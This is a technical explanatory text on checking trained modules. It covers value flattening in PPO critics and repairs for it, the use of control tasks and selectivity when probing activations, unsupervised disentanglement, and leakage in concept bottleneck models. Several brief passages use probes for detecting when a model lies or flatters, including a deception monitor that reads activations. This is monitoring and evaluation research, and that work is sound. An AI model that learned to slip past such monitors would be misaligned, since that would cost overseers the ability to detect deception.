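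Critics have done worst at tracking. In a study of critic learning in PPO, Li and colleagues estimated values at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 answers, sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point. The sampled values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved. The researchers call this value flattening. During training, the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating successes from failures, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions came from changes within answers. A developer who looked only at the first measure would have concluded that the critic was improving.

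The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses an icy grid without falling into holes. The researchers could compare the critic's predictions with the true values there, so sampling noise can't explain the result. The predictions became smoother and less accurate as the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training settings.

Wang and colleagues tested only whether the critic predicted the direction of change between points a tenth of an answer apart. The standard critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. A flat critic should score about 50%, because its tiny changes are mostly noise. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a correlation near zero between changes in the standard critic's predictions and changes in reference values estimated from 256 samples, during the main kinds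 of reasoning step.

### Does the loss itself favour flat predictions?

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared loss. Let *v̄* be the critic's average prediction over one answer. The error at each position splits into two parts:

*v*ₜ − *R* = (*v*ₜ − *v̄*) + (*v̄* − *R*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus the cross term 2(*v*ₜ − *v̄*)(*v̄* − *R*). The cross term averages to zero over the answer, because deviations from an average always cancel. That leaves

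average of (*v*ₜ − *R*)² = (*v̄* − *R*)² + average of (*v*ₜ − *v̄*)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answer succeeds, so *R* = 1. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. The average prediction is 0.5, which accounts for (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 of this loss, and the variance accounts for the other 0.05. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a lower loss on this answer, 0.25, even though the rising predictions may have been right.

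It would be a mistake to conclude that flat predictions minimise the loss in general. Take a single state with a true chance of success *p*. Over many continuations, predicting *v* costs on average

*p*(1 − *v*)² + (1 − *p*)*v*² = (*v* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *v* = *p*. With enough outcomes for every state, the best critic predicts each state's true value, however much those values vary.

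The variance term is still there, but the other term more than makes up for it. Suppose every answer starts with a value of 0.5, and one decisive step then takes it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Consider the predictions just before and just after that step:

| Critic | Predictions | Expected (*v̄* − *R*)² | Variance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
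| Flat | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the critic with the true values, varying its predictions adds 0.04 to the loss, but matching the outcomes better reduces the loss by 0.12. The identity alone therefore can't explain value flattening.

Limited training data can lead a critic to make flat predictions, with the same value at every position in an answer. A partial answer more than a few words long is usually unique, so the training data contains one outcome for it rather than hundreds. A critic could therefore reduce the loss to zero by predicting 1 throughout each successful answer and 0 throughout each failed one. A critic that can't memorise that much will still get no direct information about which step made the difference.

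Correlated updates add to the problem. Two neighbouring partial answers differ by one token, so their activations *h* are nearly the same. For a head that computes *v* = *w* · *h*, the gradient from each position is 2(*v* − *R*)*h*, so neighbouring positions change the weights in almost the same way, and their predictions move together. Li and colleagues found that these gradients stayed similar throughout training, though less so for positions farther apart.

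The remedy was to apply the loss only at widely spaced positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The critic still makes predictions at every position. Its error, after removing each answer's average, fell by 36% at the 30% position, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

A further experiment suggests that the spacing of the positions matters as well as their number. The trained model's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 45.6% with the spaced positions, 36.6% with three random positions and 37.6% with the loss applied at every token. The variance term covers three predictions in both sparse versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. However, these figures measure the model's accuracy rather than the critic's, and random positions may have covered the ends of answers less reliably.

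### Repairs and their gains

TPPO changes how the critic makes predictions. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful answers to its probability in failed ones. If the odds are even and the next token is twice as likely in successful answers as in failed ones, the odds become 2 to 1 and the value rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The logarithms of these ratios add up, so Wang and colleagues had the critic output one number per token, summed the numbers, and converted the total into a probability. They still trained the critic only on final outcomes.

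Liang and colleagues' method, πPPO, instead gives the critic other answers to the same question, each labelled right or wrong. At the last position tested, this reduced the mean squared error from about 0.15 to 0.05. The correlation with sampled changes rose from near zero to about 0.2.

The likely benefit of showing the critic other answers is that it no longer has to solve the problem alone. The paper argues that these answers reduce the uncertainty about the outcome, but the model writes its answers independently, so a given partial answer has the same true chance of success whether or not the critic sees the others. The correctness labels were essential, since without them the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 44.1%, close to the 43.5% of ordinary PPO.

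| Repair | Accuracy with 4 billion parameters | Accuracy with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a few spaced positions | 37.6% → 45.6% | 48.5% → 50.5% |
| TPPO | 34.6% → 41.6% | 37.5% → 45.9% |
| πPPO | 43.5% → 50.3% | 47.9% → 51.6% |

The gain in each row is relative to ordinary PPO in the same experiment, and these baselines differ greatly. The first two rows use the same base models and nearly the same seven benchmarks, but different training questions. For the larger model, ordinary PPO in the first row is more accurate than the repaired version in the second. The size of a gain therefore depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained.

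A large gain also does not show that the critic now performs its role. When Wang and colleagues compared critics on the same frozen model, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly in 52.7% of cases, or 53.9% after they excluded the noisiest references. The standard critic scored about 51%.

They also report that during training TPPO gave credit the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often. With a reward of 0 or 1, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives positive credit to successes and negative credit to failures. TPPO's formula keeps predictions in that range, while the standard critic's output is unbounded, so some of the improvement may come from the bounds rather than from more accurate predictions.

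Chen and colleagues did not use a critic. Their first method, Numca, averages the rewards of answers that have produced the same numbers so far. It reduced the error on number-heavy mathematics to 0.136 but did not help with science questions. Their second, Hista, finds partial answers with similar activations and gives the closest ones the most weight. It had a lower error than the critic on all five types of task tested. Adding it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for five base models, though accuracy fell slightly for one model in a newer family.

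### How a critic can fail its role and still help

A critic can be wrong about every state without biasing training on average. Its prediction depends on the text so far and not on the next token, so subtracting it shifts the credit of every possible next token by the same amount. This shift cancels out on average because the token probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all rise or fall together. In symbols, the prediction multiplies Σ ∇π(*a*), the sum of the gradients of all the token probabilities, which is the gradient of 1 and therefore zero.

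A critic can make the credit less noisy, and one that makes a constant prediction already does much of this. If the model succeeds on a question 90% of the time, the average squared credit is 0.9 without a critic and 0.09 with a constant prediction of 0.9. On a question with a 20% success rate, a constant prediction of 0.2 reduces it much less, from 0.20 to 0.16.

GRPO uses a group average in place of a critic, and the results are similar. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO scored 39.3% and ordinary PPO 37.6% with the smaller model, while with the larger model GRPO scored 47.9% and PPO 48.5%. Similar scores are what one would expect if standard critics have mostly learned the group average.

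But the cancellation holds only on average. In a limited batch of answers, errors in the critic's predictions can still change the update. PPO also makes several updates from each batch and limits their size in a way that depends on the credit. Some versions rely more directly on changes in the critic's predictions. In the most extreme version, a token's credit is *v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ, so a critic whose predictions barely change would give almost no credit to any token before the last.

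Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much poor value estimates hurt training by replacing the critic with averages of nine sampled continuations and leaving the rest of PPO unchanged. Each training step took up to twice as long for their 7-billion-parameter model, but the model reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and about a third less time. The standard critic was therefore useful enough to train with, but its poor value estimates slowed training.

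### Critic values as confidence in each step

A critic's prediction of success can work as a measure of confidence to show users alongside a finished answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the critic's prediction at the last token as the confidence in the whole answer. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic's calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.061, compared with 0.166 for the best of the paper's models that stated their confidence in words. But the critic had trained only on mathematics, and its error rose to 0.665 on factual questions.

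The predictions were a poor guide to which step in an answer was wrong. They fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it, and rose when the model verified a conclusion, not at the steps that led to it.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the critic's role, which is to predict the final outcome rather than judge the current step, but that is only part of the explanation. If the model usually corrects the mistake later, the true value barely falls and a steady prediction is correct. If the mistake usually prevents a correct outcome, like the false claim about *x* = 0, the true value falls at once and the critic's prediction should fall too. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the mistake would show which case applies.

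## Probing a module for the information its role requires

A critic head outputs one number with a known meaning, so developers can compare it with a sampled success rate. For a module that passes hundreds of activations to the next layer, they can instead train a probe to test whether the activations contain the information the module's role requires. If a module's role is to track whether the model is lying, a probe should be able to tell lies from truthful answers using the module's activations alone.

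### The procedure

1. Run the model on a varied set of inputs and save the module's activations at the same point in each, such as the last token of the answer.
2. Label every input for the property, using evidence that does not come from the module.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model's own weights fixed.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs that it did not train on.

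The most common probe is linear and calculates *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*). Here *w* · *h* is the same weighted sum of activations that a simple head calculates, *b* is a constant that the probe also learns, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers before the output, which lets it learn more complicated rules.

Separate test data are essential because a linear probe on 512 activations can almost always fit 500 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The test inputs should also come from different conversations than the training inputs. Tokens from one conversation have similar activations, so a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the conversation.

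Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 83% of the labels are "no", a probe that always outputs "no" is 83% accurate. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

### Why high accuracy is ambiguous

A probe can score 95% on held-out data even if the module does not represent the property, because the activations may represent something correlated with it. In the invented data on lies and flattery, for example, a probe that detected only whether an answer agreed with the user would score 96%.

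A probe may also compute the required information itself. Suppose a module merely copies the text of a sum such as "17 + 25 = 43" into its activations. A large enough probe with enough training could learn to add, and so determine from the copied text that the sum is wrong. Its high accuracy would then not show that the module checks sums.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe a second time on meaningless labels. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. "Run" might always have label 10 and "the" label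 37, whatever the sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
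| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes differ by only 0.1 points on the real task, but the larger one learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could have memorised the usual parts of speech of many words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

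Simple probes have the opposite weakness, because they can miss information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85%, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's activations, reached 87.98%. The attention probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gap. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained little information about the answer.

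### When the control labels are readable too

Selectivity is easiest to interpret if the control score depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that the control score also depends on the activations. They repeated the part-of-speech test on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. They tested two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a string of artificial tokens to make the model itself output the label.

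| Probe | Trained model, real labels | Trained model, control labels | Reset model, real labels | Reset model, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Nonlinear | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Resetting the model lowered the control score for all three methods, so the score does not measure only the probe's ability to memorise. The trained model makes each word's identity easier to read, and a probe that can identify the word can look up its random label. Selectivity therefore penalises a probe partly for reading information that is in the activations.

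This can reverse a judgement. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model. But on the reset model, which has learned no grammar, it scored barely above the 12.6% that comes from always giving the most common label, so prompting had apparently learned the least by itself.

Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the activations encode. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this for two measures of grammatical structure, the distance between related words and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend on the whole sentence, so they were harder to read from the activations than labels that depend only on the word. Selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed below zero. The difference between the real and control scores doesn't show which of them changed, so developers should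 report both, along with the score on a reset model.

### Designing a control for a designated role

Giving each word a random label is a good control when probing for grammar, where memorising words is the obvious shortcut. It is less useful for other roles. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects it for a character-counting task because that task has no fixed link between words and labels for a probe to memorise. The control should keep the shortcut developers are worried about and break only the labels' connection to the role. Developers can do this by shuffling labels among examples that share the relevant feature, such as topic, speaker or position in the text.

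The example of the invented lies shows why it matters to shuffle labels within groups. Suppose a probe scores 96% by reading only whether an answer agrees with the user. If developers shuffle the labels across all 2,000 answers, agreement no longer predicts the label, and the control score falls to about 50%. The probe then has a selectivity of 46 points and looks excellent. If developers instead shuffle separately among the answers that agree with the user and those that don't, 950 of the 980 agreeing answers still have the label "lie". A control probe can again score 96% by reading agreement, so selectivity is zero.

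With this control, even a perfect lie probe could have a selectivity of only 4 points, because agreement already predicts lies so well. A balanced test set gives a clearer result. Taking 30 answers from each of the four cells, the most the data allow, gives 120 answers in which agreement doesn't predict lies. A probe for agreement would score 50% on this set, and a perfect lie probe would score 100%.

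Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed LLaMA 3.1 8B using position-based controls. They had the model reason step by step and saved its hidden state at every token. They then inserted each saved state into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone.

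States from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting only a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the state's position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomised which questions succeeded.

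| Labels | Average AUROC over 25 tasks |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 |

The first control scores above 0.5, so the activations contain some information about position. But predicting from each position's success rate alone scores only 0.552, so position can't account for most of the real probe's performance. The probe could still be relying on how easy each question is. Shuffling across questions can't rule this out, because it breaks that pattern too. Shuffling the labels within each question would test it, since an easy question would keep its high success rate.

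Some roles involve tracking a quantity over time, and ordinary shuffling would destroy the regular way their labels change. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. On a parity task, where the label depends on whether a running count is odd or even, the probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% with the swapped labels and at least 99.97% with the real ones.

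A control score is an estimate, and an unlucky shuffle can make a weak result look strong. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions during training. Probes can separate seen from unseen texts by topic or style, so Braun subtracted an estimated baseline for such differences. One result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 1% of the time. After Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the baseline, the *p*-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the control score varies.

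### Encoded information and used information

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found clear cases in which a model encoded information that didn't help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They compared networks trained on this version with others trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

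In one type of network, a probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy when the network was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it was trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, so varying tense in the training data still made little difference.

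The team then replaced natural language with strings of letters. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* had no connection to the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer activations encoded it less, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details.

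Information can also be relevant to a model's task without affecting its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed the OLMo 3 32B model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time from activations at the position where the model gives its answer. The model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is what guessing would give. In the released model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Rubin and colleagues note that even the released model's results don't show that it bases its answers on the features the probe reads.

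A successful probe is therefore evidence that the information is present, but it is not enough to show that the module uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. Testing whether the module uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For some purposes, presence is enough. For example, a deception monitor that reads a model's activations can work even if the model never uses the signal the monitor reads.

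### Comparing the module with the rest of the network

A probe's success on the designated module doesn't show that the information is specific to that module. Language models pass most information forward from layer to layer, so a property may be just as readable before the module, after it, or in parts of the network with a different role. Developers need to train the same kind of probe in those places for comparison.

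Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, probed a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Before answering, the model produces several "latent tokens", which are lists of activations it feeds back into itself in place of words. A targeted loss trained these tokens to match an encoding of the relevant part of the image, so that they would carry visual evidence to the answer. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct option from three places in the basic version of the model.

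| Activations | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question tokens, before the latent tokens | 54.4% |
| Latent tokens | 32.5% |
| Point where the model gives its answer | 69.1% |

Each question had four options, but A was correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing A would score 37%. The probe on the latent tokens did worse than that, and its selectivity was below 10 points. The latent tokens might still carry visual evidence that later layers have to match to the options. But replacing the tokens with zeros lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.6 points, so the model mostly relied on information from elsewhere.

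A better score on the targeted loss did not improve accuracy. In another version of the model, the latent tokens matched their targets much more closely, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.777 instead of 0.555. But its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 70.2% for the basic version.

A copy of the network with untrained weights is another useful comparison, since it has learned no role. An untrained network still passes on information about its input, mixed together at random, and a probe can often extract it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a probe on a language model with random weights can predict better than chance whether film reviews are positive.

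A probe can score high even on an untrained module. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for the second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the untrained layers relied more on memorised words. In the experiment with nine sentences, the probe scored 37.2% on OLMo before any training, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 11.3%. Most of the 98.3% that the probe scored later therefore depended on OLMo's training, but a substantial part did not.

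*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this gap to distinguish information a probe can decode from information a model learned in training. For a trained module, the most direct comparison is usually with the same model before the module's training. With an adapter, this only requires switching it off and probing the same layer again. If a probe separates lies from truthful answers equally well with the adapter on and off, the adapter did not create that information, though it may have changed what later layers do with it.

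## Checking whether a module carries information beyond its role

A module whose activations contain the information its role requires may also carry other information, and testing its accuracy won't reveal this. Developers can probe for each kind of extra information they suspect, using the same controls as before, but they may overlook a kind that is present. Research on disentanglement shows why training alone doesn't remove the extra information, and research on concept bottleneck models has produced more general tests for it.

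### Disentanglement without labels

The appearance of an object in a picture depends on several factors, such as its size, brightness and position. A set of activations describing the picture is disentangled if each unit stands for one factor, so that changing only the object's size changes only one unit. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but most proposed definitions share this idea. Many researchers hoped that networks would learn disentangled representations from unlabelled pictures.

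Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the pictures alone can't settle the matter. A two-factor case gives the idea of the proof. Suppose an object's brightness *z*₁ and size *z*₂ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. One network has a unit for each factor. In another, the two units hold the same values rotated by 45 degrees:

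*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2  *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

An object with brightness 1 and size 1 gives *u*₁ = 1.41 and *u*₂ = 0. If its size falls to −1 and its brightness stays the same, the units become 0 and 1.41. Both have changed, so this network's units are entangled.

The pictures give no reason to prefer the first network. The probability of a pair of independent standard normal values depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², which the rotation leaves unchanged (*u*₁² + *u*₂² = *z*₁² + *z*₂²). The entangled units are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curve. If a decoder undoes the rotation before drawing from them, it will produce exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities.

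The full proof covers any number of independent factors with continuous distributions. It converts each value to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a normal distribution, rotates the results, and converts them back. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many entangled representations fit the data as well as the disentangled one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this remains true with unlimited data, but that the theorem ignores any special structure in real data, so some training methods might still tend towards the disentangled solution in practice.

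Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They used six training methods, six strengths for the penalty each method adds to encourage disentanglement, and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and a good run with poor settings often scored higher than a bad run with good settings.

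Choosing the good runs required labels. When the researchers picked settings by their scores on one dataset and retrained with a new seed, the retrained model matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset, but only 59.3% of the time on a different one.

For the most part, the penalties made the units less correlated in the noisy samples that these models use during training. But researchers normally use the average activations, without the noise, and for most methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew.

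Disentanglement is difficult to measure, and different scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study with more than 14,000 models, shows two models that look about equally disentangled. On a common score that measures how far the best unit for each factor exceeds the second best, the first model gets 0.66 and the second gets 0.33. On another score, which penalises units that respond to several factors, they get 0.77 and 0.94.

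### What a targeted loss adds

A targeted loss uses labels, which can rule out the rotated solution. If the loss requires the first unit to predict brightness, the rotated unit predicts it poorly, because it accounts for only half of the variance in brightness. So the theorem doesn't imply that a targeted loss must fail.

Factors without labels can still remain mixed with each other in the rest of the network. The labels also specify only what a labeled unit must contain, so the unit can carry other information as well. A yes-or-no label leaves particular room for this. If any positive activation means "bright" and any negative one means "dark", the activation's distance from zero can encode something else.

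### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes this problem easy to study because each of its units has a named role. In the standard version, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one part of the network predicts human-named concepts from the input, such as a bird's bill shape and wing colour. A head then computes the answer, such as the species, from those predictions alone. A person can read the concepts behind an answer and correct any that are wrong.

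Developers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. Joint training minimises

λ × (loss on the concepts) + (loss on the answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The concept outputs may be soft, with a score such as 0.85, or hard, with each score rounded to yes or no.

In these models, leakage occurs when the predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. In symbols, with *C* for the true concept, *Ĉ* for the predicted one and *Y* for the answer,

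*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from interconcept leakage, in which the score for one concept contains too much information about another.

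*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". In a simplified version with invented numbers, the model has to name a player's team, A or B, and both teams have equally many young and older players.

| Player | True concept | Soft score for "young" | Rounded score |
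|---|---|---|---|
| Young, Team A | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Young, Team B | Yes | 0.85 | Yes |
| Older, Team A | No | 0.15 | No |
| Older, Team B | No | 0.05 | No |

Knowing whether a player is young reveals nothing about the team, so *I*(*C*; *Y*) is 0 bits. The soft score identifies the team every time, so *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) is 1 bit. The score still separates young players from older ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The leak also barely raises the concept loss, which averages 0.107 for these scores and would average 0.105 if the model gave 0.90 to every young player and 0.10 to every older one.

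### Why the usual loss is not a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing all of the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

Joint training favors putting extra information in the module's output, because that information lowers the loss on the answer. Parisini and colleagues trained models on an artificial task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. When they gave the concept loss a hundredth of the answer loss's weight, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept itself.

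But leakage can also occur when the concept part has never trained on the answer. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues from 2021. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The researchers trained the concept part first, then the head. They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". The model should have done no better than guessing, but its accuracy was about 69%.

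This happens because a concept score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Digits with different shapes lie at different distances, and the head can learn which distances go with odd digits. Also in 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage under joint training. They also examined which parts of an image influenced each concept prediction, and found that accurate predictions sometimes depended on parts irrelevant to the concept.

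Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a third term to the loss that makes the activation predictable from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the activation towards 3 for every "yes" and towards −3 for every "no". Random noise added to the activations blurs any small differences that remain. In the basketball example, the young players' scores of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to activations of about 2.9 and 1.7 before conversion to probabilities. The new term would pull both towards 3, making the teams harder to tell apart. The loss still has two other terms, so a large enough gain on the answer could outweigh the new one.

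### Predicting the answer from irrelevant concepts

The first test is modeled on the odd-or-even experiment. Developers take concepts that should be useless for predicting the answer and check whether the model's scores for those concepts predict it anyway.

Debole and colleagues turned this into a leakage measure between 0 and 1. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true labels and one from the model's scores, using the first concept only, then the first two, and so on. The measure is the average advantage of the model's scores over the true labels, counting any disadvantage as zero.

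Standard concept bottleneck models had leakage scores of 0.10 on bird species, 0.18 on artificial pictures of solid shapes, and 0.41 on a task of labelling celebrities as male or female. The shapes model leaked even though its concept predictions were accurate (AUROC 0.99) and apparently well separated (disentanglement score 0.99). In the celebrity task, the concept predictions for "big lips" and "bald" leaked the most.

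As with linear probes, a low result doesn't rule out information that a more flexible head could use. In the basketball example, the four scores in order belong to teams B, A, B and A. No single cut-off separates the teams, so this test would miss most of the leak.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures leakage as *I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*), the information that the predicted concepts *Ĉ* add about the answer *Y* once the true concepts *C* are known. This measure also detects leakage when a module loses some information about its concept and replaces it with other information, which the simple comparison of totals can miss. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average loss is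 than the first's.

In tests on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell when the leakage fell, but its size depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, although leakage itself cannot be. The method is therefore better suited to comparing versions of a module than to certifying that one has no leakage.

### Comparing soft and rounded outputs

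In the basketball example, rounding the scores removes all information about the team. If a model's accuracy falls sharply when developers round its concept scores and retrain the head, the head was probably using information in the decimals.

Lockhart and colleagues ran this comparison on several small tasks with two possible answers. They also tried a third kind of output, for which they ran the concept part many times with random units switched off, rounded each result, and averaged them. If 70% of the runs gave "yes", the output was 0.7.

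| Task | Soft | Rounded | Average of rounded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the answer | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Concept absent from every example | 98.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Odd or even, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Uncertainty about the concept is a clue to the answer | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

In the first three tasks, the true concepts don't help predict the answer, and rounding correctly reduces accuracy to chance. The last task shows why a fall in accuracy after rounding doesn't prove leakage. Lockhart and colleagues made the concept ambiguous in examples with one of the two answers, so a score near 0.5 was legitimate evidence, which rounding destroyed. The averaged output kept most of that evidence without restoring the leak in the other tasks.

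Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded concepts can't leak if its two parts are trained separately. Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) as showing that hard (rounded) concepts can leak too, though less. A rounded module's mistakes could carry the extra information. If a detector for 3s often mistakes 5s and 9s for 3s but rarely mistakes even digits for them, a wrong detection is still a clue that the digit is odd.

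### Correcting a concept by hand

The third test checks how the answer changes when a person corrects a concept. If the module contains only the concept, correcting a mistake should improve the answer on average, and confirming a correct prediction should barely change the answer.

A correction replaces the old activation with a new number. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite activation, so developers commonly use the 95th percentile of the unit's activations for "yes" and the 5th for "no". In the basketball example, these correspond to scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose a user confirms that a young player on Team B is young. The score changes from 0.85 to 0.95, and the head now predicts Team A. Even though the model had already identified every player's age correctly, confirming them all would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

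In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation for why corrections can make leaky models less accurate. A correction supplies exactly the intended information and erases the leaked information the head had been relying on.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

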